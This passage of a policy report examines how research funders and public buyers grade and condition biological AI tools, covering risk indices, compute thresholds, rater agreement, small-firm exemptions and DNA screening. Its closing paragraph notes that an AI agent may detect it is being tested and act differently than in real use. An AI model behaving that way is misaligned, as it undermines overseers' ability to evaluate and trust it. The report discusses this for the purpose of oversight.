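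RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* graded 13 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they should get case-by-case follow-up. The other 29, about half, needed no immediate action. If these grades are right, a funder could attach light conditions to many advanced tools and save its experts' time for the rest.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that eight of the 13 tools that the index classed as potentially dangerous (61.5%) were fully open-source. That share is partly a product of the method, because a tool that anyone can download scores higher for availability. It is more telling that the index showed no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility. Developers were evidently not holding back the more dangerous tools, so a funder can't assume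 that a tool is harmless because its makers released it.

A combined grade can also mislead a funder that uses it to decide on access. A dangerous tool may get a milder grade because its developers have kept it private. If the funder then relaxed the access rules because of that grade, more people could get the tool and the milder grade would no longer be justified. NTI avoids this problem by grading capability first and then using that grade to decide on access.

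### Computing power as a substitute

Legislators have good reasons to favor computing power as a measure. A developer can estimate it before training starts and log it afterwards, and two people who read the same log will get the same number. No scale of capability is nearly as easy to estimate in advance or as consistent from one assessor to another.

For biological tools, though, training compute is the wrong measure of risk. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* catalogued 1,196 models, most of them released since September 2024. Among those with known compute, training took between 10^17 operations (about a day on one graphics chip) and 10^24. The largest run was a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold.

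Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because size is a poor guide to ability among biological tools. Epoch AI says that computing power "does not appear to be the primary bottleneck" and that the supply of good data matters more. Aharony writes that in several classes of biological model, larger models don't consistently beat smaller ones. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that purpose-built tools still outperform large general ones on specific tasks. A threshold low enough to catch a small specialised model would also catch many harmless ones. Epoch AI also found that 253 of the models in its catalogue were adaptations of existing ones, and adapting a model can take very little computing power.

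Training compute is becoming a less useful measure for general-purpose models too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with under 10^26 operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier. California's SB 53 uses 10^26 operations as its threshold, so a company as efficient as Anthropic could build several leading models without reaching it. Kaplan's statement covers most of the models but not all, so the strongest may have used more.

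Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, concluded that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone can miss capable models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has since June proposed 10^25 for large developers, and McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. Companies seldom ask for rules that would cover more of their own products, which makes the admission somewhat more credible. But if the threshold has to fall by a factor of ten within a year or so of the law's passage, it will probably have to fall again.

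Secrecy also makes it hard for public buyers to grade risk by computing power. Our World in Data, a research publisher, noted in December 2026 that about half of the notable AI models in Epoch AI's main database have no figure for the computing used to train them, including many of the newest leading models. A city choosing between chatbots built on those models can't look the number up, whereas a funder can ask its own grantee for the logs. The funder could look more closely at very large training runs, but it shouldn't waive the review just because a run is small.

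### Applicants who underrate themselves

Applicants for CEPI funding score the risk of their own tools, and in the EU's research programme, ethics experts found more than twice as many issues as applicants had declared. Self-interest explains some of this underreporting, but inexperience may explain as much. Epoch AI found a documented risk assessment for only 2.5% of the models in its catalogue, and 60% of the models that had one were frontier language models, so few academic groups can have had much practice at assessing risk.

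RAND is building a calculator that will let developers enter a tool's characteristics and their release plans and get a risk rating with suggested safeguards. RAND says the result won't be a safety certificate, and a funder shouldn't treat it as one. A calculator can correct an honest mistake, but an applicant who wants a low score can still enter answers that understate the risk.

The usual remedy is to have a second rater score the same file without seeing the applicant's score. It also helps to ask applicants for facts rather than opinions, such as "Will outsiders be able to download the weights?", because a funder can check the answer later. Applicants tend to be optimistic when asked for a judgment such as "How much does the tool lower barriers?"

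A funder could find out why applicants underrate risk by asking each one to score their own proposal and another team's, and having an independent panel score both. Suppose the panel's average is 2.6 on a four-point scale. If applicants give their own tools 1.8 and other people's 2.5, they can recognise risk but underrate it in their own work, and the funder needs independent ratings. If they give 1.8 to both, they need training and better instructions, and the calculator might then be enough.

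### Raters who disagree

A second rater is useful only if other raters would give much the same grade. For the five researchers who want to publish a model that designs vaccine antigens, one rater could choose NTI's level 1, because the model works on a single protein and was trained on published data. Another could choose level 2, because the group will have tested its designs in the laboratory. The researchers may publish the weights at level 1 but should give them only to identifiable users at level 2, so their release plan depends on who rates the model.

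A simple percentage of agreement would hide this problem, because most tools are low-risk and raters can agree on those almost by default. Suppose two raters sort 100 tools into "low" and "high", and each calls ten of them high. They agree that 83 are low and three are high, and split on the other 14. That is 86% agreement, which sounds respectable. But two people who each picked ten tools at random would agree 82% of the time on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

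kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.86 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 here, or about 0.22, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Many researchers want at least 0.6 before they rely on a rating scale, and a funder deciding on irreversible releases might reasonably want more.

A funder could run the experiment cheaply by having ten trained raters independently grade the same 40 tool descriptions, including plenty of borderline cases. With four ordered levels, it would measure agreement using a weighted kappa, which counts a split between levels 1 and 4 as worse than one between 1 and 2. It should also report how often raters disagree about which conditions apply, since other disagreements don't affect the applicant. If raters reliably separated levels 1 and 4 but could not reliably tell 2 from 3, the funder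 should merge the middle levels.

Outsiders can't run this test on the Global Risk Index because the index doesn't name the 57 tools. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, think the omission is deliberate, since a list of the most dangerous tools could help someone misuse them. RAND and CLTR could still have a second team grade the same tools in private and publish only the kappa.

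Clearer criteria should reduce disagreement. Experts at a workshop described in RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* recommended specific, measurable indicators with "if–then" thresholds for cases where nobody can quantify the whole risk. A funder might require that if a team trains a model on unpublished pathogen data and plans to release the weights, an outside evaluator must test the model first. Two raters are unlikely to disagree about whether that rule applies. For grades that still need judgement, the funder can send every file that either rater calls high to a third rater. In the example, that means a manageable 17 files out of 100.

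Raters can agree perfectly on a grade and still be wrong if they share a mistaken belief. Only testing the tools can correct that mistake, and the workshop's participants also called for safe stand-in environments in which to run the tests.

### Averages that hide a severe score

A funder that scores several questions has to combine the scores into one decision, and CEPI lets its reviewers choose how. Averaging, the obvious method, can rank tools in the wrong order. In this invented example, a funder scores three tools from 1 to 5 on four questions.

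| Tool | Harm if misused | Ease of use | Novelty of designs | Range of organisms | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 5 |

The average ranks tool A first, although tool B could do by far the most damage. It also gives B and C the same score, even though C is a harmless program that is easy to run. Adding more questions makes this worse, since a single 5 among eight 1s gives an average of about 1.4.

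Taking the highest score would flag B but give C the same grade, and with enough questions almost every tool will score a 5 on something. A better rule is to use the harm score as a gate, so that any tool scoring 4 or 5 for harm goes to a full review, whatever its other scores, and the average only sorts the rest. B would then go to review, while A and C would stay on ordinary terms. The reviewers may still decide that modest safeguards are enough for B because so few people could use it.

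A check on rater agreement can miss this failure if it compares only the totals. One rater might score a tool 5, 1, 1 and 1, while another scores it 2, 2, 2 and 2. Both average 2.0, yet the raters disagree on every question, including the one that matters most. The funder should therefore calculate agreement separately for each question and hold the harm question to the strictest standard, because the gate relies on that score. It could then ask a panel to decide, without seeing any totals, which tools need a full review. The best rule comes closest to the panel's decisions without letting through any tool the panel chose for full review.

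### Grades that go out of date

A grade describes a tool as it was when it was assessed. The developers may later add training data, release weights they had kept private, or extend the tool to new organisms. Other people may also adapt it. Epoch AI counted 58 models built on ESM-2, a family of protein models, and a grade for the original wouldn't cover what each team added.

A tool's risk can also change while the tool stays the same. Zakaria warns that the risk changes fundamentally when someone connects a biological tool to general-purpose AI that can plan and reason. Suppose a rater in 2024 gave a tool a lower risk rating because only a skilled programmer could run it. That reason weakens as AI agents get better at running such tools.

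A grant agreement can keep risk grades current by listing the changes that require a new grade, such as new training data, a new way of getting access or a link to an AI agent, and by giving every grade an expiry date. RAND, which calls existing assessments "mostly static", wants its observatory to do something similar for the whole field. It plans to track new tools continuously, with a language model sorting them first and experts reviewing the cases that matter.

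Regrading works for a hosted tool because the host can tighten user checks the next day, but it does little once a model's weights are public. So before an open release, raters should grade the tool on how others could plausibly adapt it, even if this raises some grades and annoys some developers. They should also assume that AI agents will keep getting better at running it.

To learn how long a grade stays valid, a funder could ask the same raters to grade a set of tools again after a year, without showing them their earlier answers. The set should include tools that have changed and tools that haven't. The raters would assume the AI agents of a year earlier for some of the unchanged tools and current agents for the rest. If grades change even when neither the tool nor the agents have changed, the raters are inconsistent and the criteria need revising. If the grades of unchanged tools change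 only when the raters assume newer agents, advances in agents are changing the risk, and the funder should set expiry dates by the pace of general-purpose AI instead of waiting for developers to report changes to their tools.

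## Should small actors get lighter conditions, or help in meeting the same ones?

Even when raters agree that a tool is high-risk, the team that built it may be unable to afford the required safeguards. A funder or public buyer can then waive some requirements or help the team meet all of them.

People who favour exemptions worry mainly about competition. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026) describes a report which found that accumulated rules raise compliance costs and create barriers to market entry. If only large suppliers can meet a public buyer's conditions, the buyer gets fewer bids and depends more on each supplier. In research, the loss is harder to see because it consists of projects that nobody starts.

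The objection is that a model that designs dangerous viral proteins can do the same harm whether four people trained it or four hundred.

Much of the disagreement depends on which duties would be lightened. Cutting a 30-page form to five pages saves a small firm money and reduces protection only a little if the right questions remain. Skipping an outside evaluation saves more, but the people the tool might harm bear the risk.

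### Lighter duties

The EU's AI Act is a law, but public buyers copy many of its duties into contracts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, lets small and medium-sized firms supply their technical documentation on a simplified form. The European Commission must write the form, and the bodies that assess high-risk systems must accept it. Firms must still cover the same elements. The Act also scales its quality management requirements to a provider's size, but every provider must keep "the degree of rigour and the level of protection" that compliance requires. Both provisions reduce the demands on paperwork and organisation without lowering the standard for the product.

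Small firms also get lower maximum fines, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. For a breach of most high-risk duties, the maximum for a large firm is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small firm it is whichever is lower, so one with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €60,000. The cap keeps one mistake from bankrupting a start-up. But if the safeguard it skipped would have cost €80,000, paying the fine is cheaper, unless the authorities also order the system off the market.

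Extra time is another form of relief, but large firms get the same delay to the Act's high-risk duties, so it doesn't narrow the gap between large and small firms. Legislators also softened the duty to train staff in AI for everyone, partly because it burdened smaller firms. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". That seems fair for small firms with high-risk products, which have less to write but still have to do the testing.

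A buyer can do more for small firms by letting them prove compliance later. In July 2026, the US Department of Veterans Affairs clarified that cloud vendors don't need a certificate from FedRAMP, the federal cloud-security programme, to win a contract (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*). A ten-person firm can therefore bid first and pay for certification once it has a customer. This is safe if the firm is certified before the agency puts veterans' records on the system. A funder could likewise let a team complete an outside evaluation after the grant is awarded, as long as the evaluation is due before the team publishes its model's weights.

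Some rules assign duties by role instead of size. GSA, for example, passes its clause only to subcontractors that handle government data. The AI Act requires a firm that builds a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and access they will provide. People who publish components under a free, open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. That exemption suits a volunteer who publishes a data-cleaning library and never learns who uses it. It would work poorly for grants that fund biological AI tools, because publishing the weights of those tools is the dangerous step.

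In the UK, the Procurement Act 2023 requires public buyers to have regard to the barriers that small and medium-sized suppliers face, and to consider whether they can remove or reduce them. A supplier falls into this group if it has fewer than 250 staff and a turnover of no more than about £44 million, as ICAEW's *The Procurement Act 2023* (2024) explains. GCA, the British government's commercial agency, lists barriers such as long and complex procedures, late notice of upcoming contracts, and buyers who favour suppliers they already know. A buyer can fix all of these without changing its safety tests.

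The UK buyer has less freedom to waive the test itself. The Act requires the buyer to treat suppliers equally unless a difference between them justifies different treatment, and to take all reasonable steps to avoid giving any of them an unfair advantage. If a city tested a large firm's fraud tool but excused a smaller competitor's, the large firm could reasonably object.

The Act has been in force only since February 2025, and most available figures cover the period before then. Local Government Lawyer cites research by the British Chambers of Commerce showing that small and medium-sized firms received 35% of local government spending in 2024 but only 11% of central government spending. Later figures could show whether those shares rise, but not whether AI conditions affected them.

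### Help with the same duties

CEPI says in its AI risk form that it may pay for safeguards, so a small team can get a quote for an outside evaluation and include it in the proposal. But CEPI doesn't promise to pay, and it gives no amount or test for who qualifies, so a team deciding whether to apply can't count on the money.

CEPI's help for poorer countries is mostly for laboratories. Its pilot programme offers partners training and peer support towards ISO 35001, an international standard for managing biological risks. Laboratories volunteer for the pilot, so those with the weakest safeguards may not take part. CEPI also pays for emerging leaders from the Global South to attend biosecurity events. Neither form of help would provide model testing for a software team in Nairobi.

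In their framework for NTI, Carter and Butchello want funders to offer free or low-cost computing to developers who host their models and manage access properly, and to pay for new hosting platforms and standard licences. They base these recommendations on interviews. One small organisation had built a tool that tests whether DNA suppliers' screening can catch disguised sequences. It expected to spend staff time checking each user, and more money on lawyers for data agreements and export controls. A small foundation had already spent significant time and legal fees on its licensing. Staff at US national laboratories, by contrast, were confident that they already had the computers, lawyers and procedures.

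A shared platform costs less per tool because its staff can check a scientist once and then give them access to several tools. Interviewees warned that it would still be expensive to build and maintain, and that scientists abroad might distrust one run by the US government. Developers can already use the commercial site Hugging Face to make people register and accept a licence before downloading a model. This costs little, but everyone who completes those steps gets a copy of the model's weights.

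Carter and Olsen write that no off-the-shelf safeguards exist for biological AI tools, and CEPI is still working with the philanthropy Sentinel Bio to build a managed-access system for its own platform. A service that offers small teams free hosting with proper user checks is therefore still mostly a proposal.

Requiring large companies to share information about their AI would help small suppliers at no cost to the public. Small suppliers told GSA that they couldn't get information or signed assurances from the large companies whose models they used. The amended AI Act addresses part of this problem. If a firm turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over adequate technical documentation, disclose the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and give access for testing. But this duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified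 that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A large supplier can add that restriction to its standard terms, which small customers can't negotiate.

The Act also requires every EU country to have a regulatory sandbox running by August 2027, in which firms test new AI under official supervision. If the Commission's AI Office sets up an EU-wide sandbox, small firms must get priority there.

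### One assessment for many buyers

A supplier with ten public customers may have to prove the same thing ten times. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) point out in *AI Governance through Markets* that an outside audit helps buyers by verifying a supplier's claims about itself. If buyers accept one another's audits, the supplier avoids most of the repeated cost. For example, FedRAMP lets federal agencies reuse its security assessment of a cloud service.

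The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, complained that the old version of FedRAMP often took 12 to 18 months to review a new product (quoted in FedRAMP, 2025). Firms also usually needed a federal agency to sponsor them, which was hard for a company with no federal customers.

The redesigned programme, FedRAMP 20x, no longer requires a sponsor and replaces much of the written evidence with automated checks that the security works. It began as a pilot in 2025 and became widely available in June 2026, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). The entry tier, Class A, accepts a SOC 2 Type II audit report, which many software firms already have. Once a federal customer uses the service, the firm has 12 months to begin moving to a higher class (FedRAMP, 2026).

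Which of the higher classes applies depends on how agencies use the service. Executive Gov says Class B covers light or small-scale use, while Class C covers services that a whole agency may adopt or that support important government work. A small firm can therefore start under the lighter standard, but it has to meet the stricter one once its product is used more widely or for more important work.

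Firms have shown interest in FedRAMP 20x. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* counts 26 complete submissions to the first pilot, and reviewers finished only 13 of them during that phase. The second pilot, which limited who could enter, drew 14 qualifying submissions (FedRAMP, 2026). After the general launch, the programme received nearly 30 marketplace listing forms in under a month. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that the first company certified in Class C under the full process was Perplexity, a well-funded AI search company.

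None of these counts separates small firms from large ones, so we can't tell from them whether the redesign helps the firms that struggled before. In August 2025 GSA estimated that approval took about five weeks, down from over a year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025). But GSA (2025) announced 114 authorisations by July, more than double the previous year's total, and only four services had come through the 20x pilot, so 20x can't explain most of the increase in approvals that year.

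The first pilot also showed that suppliers would have to involve their engineers heavily. That may suit a firm of ten developers with no compliance office.

FedRAMP certifies only security, but public buyers could also share the general part of an AI assessment, such as tests for leaked data or weak guardrails, and each run the local part on its own records. But a lax shared assessment would mislead every buyer that relied on it. Research funders could divide the work similarly. NTI plans a Bio Funders Forum where signatories of its Compact can compare practices. If they also accepted one another's reviews, a team applying to three of them could complete one assessment instead of three.

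### Side effects

A size threshold gives firms a reason to stay below it. Suppose a funder exempts grants of up to $250,000, and the safeguards it requires above that limit cost $100,000. A team that asks for $300,000 keeps $200,000 for research, so it would do better to ask for $250,000. It would need a grant of more than $350,000 to have more left for research than the exempt grant provides. The team could also split its project into two exempt halves.

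Researchers have documented this behaviour outside AI. The economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in 2016 that far more French firms had 49 employees than 50, the number at which many labour rules began to apply. According to the European Parliament's *Simplified rules for small “mid-cap” companies* (2026), three committees backed extending various small-firm exemptions to somewhat larger firms, to avoid "cliff-edge situations" when a company outgrows the limit. The amended AI Act extends its simpler form and several other measures in this way. A firm can now hire its 250th employee without losing them, but it faces another limit at 750.

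The second side effect, prime contractors dropping small subcontractors, is so far a prediction. GSA's vetting rule favours suppliers that have their paperwork ready, but it is too new to show whether it has changed who gets subcontracts. Excusing small subcontractors from testing their models could make the problem worse, because a prime contractor that is still responsible for the results would have one more reason to choose a bigger firm. That reason would be weaker if the small firm had a certificate the prime contractor could rely on.

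Large firms might also route risky work through small ones. For AI safety conditions, this is plausible but undocumented. US authorities say large firms have done something similar to win contracts reserved for small businesses. In 2022 TriMark USA, a seller of kitchen equipment, agreed to pay $48.5 million to settle allegations that its subsidiaries had manipulated such contracts. The EU's definition of a small firm counts the staff and turnover of linked companies, so a subsidiary of a large group wouldn't qualify. But a drug company could still give its data to an independent four-person team and wait for the team to publish a model.

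### One team under three sets of terms

Suppose a four-person open-source team gets a $250,000 grant to build a model that designs viral proteins. The team will train the model on the genomes of high-risk viruses and validate it with new laboratory data, so the model belongs at level 4 of NTI's framework, where even a hosted model needs user checks.

Carter and Butchello's interviewees named the kinds of cost but not the amounts, so all the prices in this example are invented. If the team arranges the safeguards alone, they cost $100,000: $40,000 for the outside evaluation, $20,000 for two years of hosting, $15,000 for legal work on the licence and terms of use, and $25,000 for 250 user checks at two hours each and $50 an hour. A shared platform with standard licences might cut hosting to $5,000, legal work to $3,000 and user checks to $12,000. The evaluation would still cost $40,000 because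 the evaluators have the same model to test, so the total would be $60,000.

| | Exemption | Full duties, no help | Full duties, with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of safeguards | $0 | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| Who pays | Nobody | The team, from its grant | The funder, on top of the grant |
| Left for research | $250,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| Funder's total cost | $250,000 | $250,000 | $310,000 |
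| Who can use the model | Anyone | Users whom the team has checked | Users whom the platform has checked |
| Remaining risk | High and permanent, because anyone can copy and adapt the model | Lower if the team keeps up the checks | Lower, though an impostor could pass the checks or a thief could steal the weights |

The exemption is the cheapest choice for everyone except the people whom the model might harm.

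Full duties without help look as safe as full duties with help, but only if the team accepts the duties and carries them out. If the team costs $25,000 a month, paying for the safeguards shortens its research from ten months to six. The team might turn down the grant, find money elsewhere and publish the model openly, which leaves the same risk as an exemption would. It might also take the grant but neglect the user checks when the one person doing them gets busy.

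Helping this team adds 24% to the funder's cost for the project, but most projects won't need help. Suppose the funder makes 40 grants of $250,000, or $10 million in total. If four of the tools are high-risk, helping those teams costs $240,000, or 2.4% of the budget. If high-risk tools were as common as in the Global Risk Index, about nine of the 40 teams would need help, which would cost $540,000, or 5.4% of the budget. The funder would have to give up two or three ordinary grants to pay for that.

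If the same team built a level 1 tool, NTI's framework would let anyone download it, and most of these costs would disappear. The funder could then waive the hosting and user checks as safely for a large laboratory as for a small one, so it wouldn't need a size threshold.

The help also has to continue after the grant ends, because hosting and user checks cost money for as long as people use the model. A team of four may break up when its funding ends, and publishing the weights would then be the easiest way to keep the model available. The grant agreement should name who will take over the hosting and require the team to shut the model down if nobody does.

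## Do conditions change what developers and suppliers do?

The four-person team could sign its grant agreement, take the money and let the user checks lapse after a few busy months. A condition works only if the recipient wants the money enough to accept the terms, the funder or buyer can tell whether the recipient has kept them, and the recipient loses something by breaking them.

A rough sum connects the three. A recipient that cared only about money would comply when:

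cost of complying < chance of getting caught × loss if caught

Suppose the safeguards cost $100,000 and the worst penalty is repaying the $250,000 grant. Compliance then pays only if the team thinks it has at least a 40% chance of being caught without them. If a breach would also shut the team out of $5 million in future awards, a 2% chance is enough. Most researchers don't reason this coldly, and many would comply anyway. But the example shows that a heavy penalty can make up for limited inspection, as long as there is some. It also shows that funders and buyers have the most power over recipients that depend on them. Others can refuse the conditions, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon's terms.

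### Open-access mandates

Research funders have long used open-access mandates, which require grant-holders to make their papers free to read. This condition is easy to check because anyone with a web browser can see whether a paper is free. *Do authors comply with mandates for open access?* (Larivière and Sugimoto, 2018) analysed compliance with the mandates of 12 funders in North America and Europe. About 1.3 million papers fell under those mandates. Two-thirds of them were free to read, according to The Publication Plan's *Do authors comply with funder-mandated open access policies?* (2018).

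So even when checking takes almost no effort, about a third of the papers didn't comply. The mandates may account for only part of the two-thirds that did, since some authors would have made their papers free anyway. Compliance also varied greatly between funders. Differences between disciplines could explain some of that variation, but so could differences in whether funders followed up on missing papers.

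Wellcome and the US National Institutes of Health have withheld grant money over papers that weren't free to read. Comparing compliance before and after a funder starts doing this would exaggerate the effect because, as the Open Scholarship Policy Observatory notes, compliance was rising anyway. If one funder's rate rose from 60% to 80% after it began withholding payments, while the rate at funders that changed nothing rose from 60% to 70%, the penalty would account for about 10 of the 20 percentage points.

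AI safety conditions are harder to enforce than open-access conditions, because a funder can see that a paper is behind a paywall but can't tell remotely whether a team has stopped checking its users.

### Cyber Essentials

Since 2014, the UK government has required some of its suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, a security certificate that covers five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, user access, protection against malware and prompt security updates. Central government asks for it in contracts that involve personal information or certain IT products and services. At the basic level, a supplier fills in a self-assessment that a senior manager signs and a certification body reviews. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing of the supplier's systems. Both certificates last a year.

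The government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (Pye Tait Consulting, 2024) surveyed 606 organisations that held or had held a certificate and 516 that never had. It also interviewed 33 of the current or former certificate holders.

The survey supports the idea that suppliers respond to financial incentives. The most common main reason users gave for first getting certified was that government contracts required it (35%). Users also reported that a third of the contracts they had signed in the past year called for the certificate. But few organisations without such a reason have joined the scheme. The Record reported that just over 31,000 of the more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate in February 2024.

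It is less clear how much the certified organisations changed. They thought it highly likely that they would have put the five controls in place without certification. Pye Tait suspected some overconfidence, because organisations that had never been certified were about as confident in their security. Some users also said in interviews that certification had exposed weaknesses they hadn't known about. A smaller result gives another reason to doubt that the controls would have been in place anyway. Of 53 organisations that had the broader ISO 27001 security certificate but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five controls.

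The best-known evidence that Cyber Essentials lowers risk comes from insurance. Pye Tait cites 2022 data in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. By the scheme's tenth anniversary, the figure was 92%. The minister responsible said in the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* that "we can now prove" that the scheme works.

Neither figure proves that. According to the NCSC, the government's cyber security centre, the 92% comes from the company that provides the free insurance bundled with certification. A bigger problem is that careful organisations are more likely to get certified. Suppose careful firms make one claim per 100 policies a year and careless firms make five. If all the careful firms and none of the careless ones got certified, the certified group would make 80% fewer claims even if the certificate had no effect.

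Laboratory evidence is better on whether the controls work. Pye Tait cites a 2015 study in which the controls mitigated 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities tested, and none were mitigated without them. Suppliers that newly adopt the controls therefore probably reduce their risk somewhat, but the study doesn't show how many adopted them because of a contract.

The minister said that requiring certificates from suppliers reduces the incidents that reach the buyer, which is the important outcome for a public buyer. Only 8% of the users Pye Tait surveyed had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage supply-chain risk, and 57% said it was too difficult to judge.

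### Buying synthetic DNA

The closest precedent for conditions on biological AI tools is the screening of synthetic DNA orders. A design on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody makes it, and many laboratories order the DNA from commercial suppliers. These suppliers can screen each order by comparing the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and by checking who the customer is. The US government has tried for more than 15 years to make this normal practice.

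*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts how US screening policy began with voluntary guidance in 2010, which industry turned into standards. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI then led to a condition on research funding. In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which gave agencies 180 days to start requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that followed its practices. The framework relied heavily on suppliers to vouch for their own compliance.

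President Trump signed a new order on biological research on 5 May 2025 that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The health department's page on the policy, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, carried a notice that a new version would follow. The administration still supported the condition on federal research money, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for enforcing it instead of relying on voluntary attestation. But the deadline passed, and the framework still hadn't been replaced in July 2026, according to Legis1, which cites the Congressional Research Service.

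The White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. It takes effect in phases and will be in full force in October 2027, so as of December 2026 there is no record of compliance to judge. But its design deals with all three requirements better than the 2024 version did.

Many American biology laboratories depend on federal money, so few can realistically refuse the condition. Under the policy, suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory, must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will check compliance by verifying the screening software and sending test orders to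 see whether suppliers catch dangerous sequences.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that violating the policy can mean immediate loss of funding, up to five years without federal money and liability under the False Claims Act. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so even a university that could tolerate losing one grant has good reason to control what its laboratories buy.

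The condition still applies only to people who take federal research money. A private laboratory can use a supplier that doesn't screen, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Hopkins (2026), however, argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that access to the American market could spread screening abroad without a treaty. That is plausible for large companies that sell to American universities, since running one system for all customers may be simpler than running two. It is less likely for a small company that can choose its customers.

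*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which relays reporting from *Science*, quotes scientists who welcomed the policy but pointed to other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that someone could order many fragments shorter than 50 base pairs from different suppliers and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules for benchtop machines cover only new ones, and that they encourage but do not require manufacturers to take back old ones. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted whether NIST would get enough money for the work it must do in a short time. If NIST doesn't get that money, the payer's ability to check compliance will be the weakest part of the policy.

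Even a supplier that screens every order as required could miss AI-designed variants of proteins of concern. Aharony cites research in which AI protein-design methods produced variants of 72 such proteins that got past existing DNA screening. NTI therefore wants Congress to have NIST test screening software against AI-designed sequences, and to extend screening to every supplier that sells in the United States.

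The long delay is also a warning for AI funders, because suppliers that had invested in screening spent a year and a half not knowing what the US government would require next.

### What is known about AI

US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that their high-impact AI met OMB's seven minimum practices. That deadline is weak evidence of what agencies did, because each agency is the main source of information on its own compliance.

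Outsiders can see an agency's public inventory of AI uses and the summaries of its waivers. But an agency that reports no waivers may have followed every required practice, may have classified its systems as lower-risk, or may not know about a tool one of its offices uses. The sanction is also weak, because the agency itself has to switch off a system its staff rely on.

An auditor could get further by starting with purchase records and asking the agency to explain any AI product it bought but left out of its inventory. These records would not include free tools. The auditor could then ask for the test results for a sample of the high-impact systems and repeat some of the tests.

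Epoch AI found a documented safeguard for 3.2% of the 1,196 models in its catalogue of biological AI tools. More than half of those with a safeguard were large general-purpose language models. Among the leading language models, 95% had a safeguard, compared with 1.4% of the other models, or roughly 17. An earlier count of 375 biological tools found safeguards for 3%, so there is little sign of progress.

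Most of the models probably had no safety condition attached, and CEPI's policy dates only from February 2026, so these numbers don't show that funders' conditions fail. The count is more useful as a baseline, since it shows that academic teams almost never document a safeguard without conditions. The figure for leading language models shows that developers can do much better, but those developers have large safety staffs and face far more public attention than a university group.

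A count of safeguards also does not show whether they work, as Epoch AI itself stresses. Of the specialised biological models with safeguards, 35% had dangerous sequences filtered out of their training data. Users may be able to undo the effect of this filtering if the weights are public.

Safeguards on language models vary widely in strength. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes how the organisation tested many models with prompts about dangerous biology. The most cautious model refused almost all of the prompts, and the least cautious refused under 10%. Every open-weight model refused fewer than half. If a funder asked only whether a model refuses dangerous requests, almost every developer in that range could truthfully answer "yes". The funder would learn more by setting a minimum refusal rate on prompts the developer hasn't seen and a limit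 on how many harmless questions the model may refuse.

### Can buyers test a model themselves?

A public buyer can check a supplier's promise by testing the product before accepting it. This works fairly well for the city's fraud tool because the tool scores each claim from the data in its file, so a file should get the same score in a test as in a real case.

AI agents are harder to test. A buyer may want to know whether an agent will stop when it meets a warning or a locked folder. If the agent detects that it is being tested, its behaviour in the test may not reliably predict what it will do in real use.

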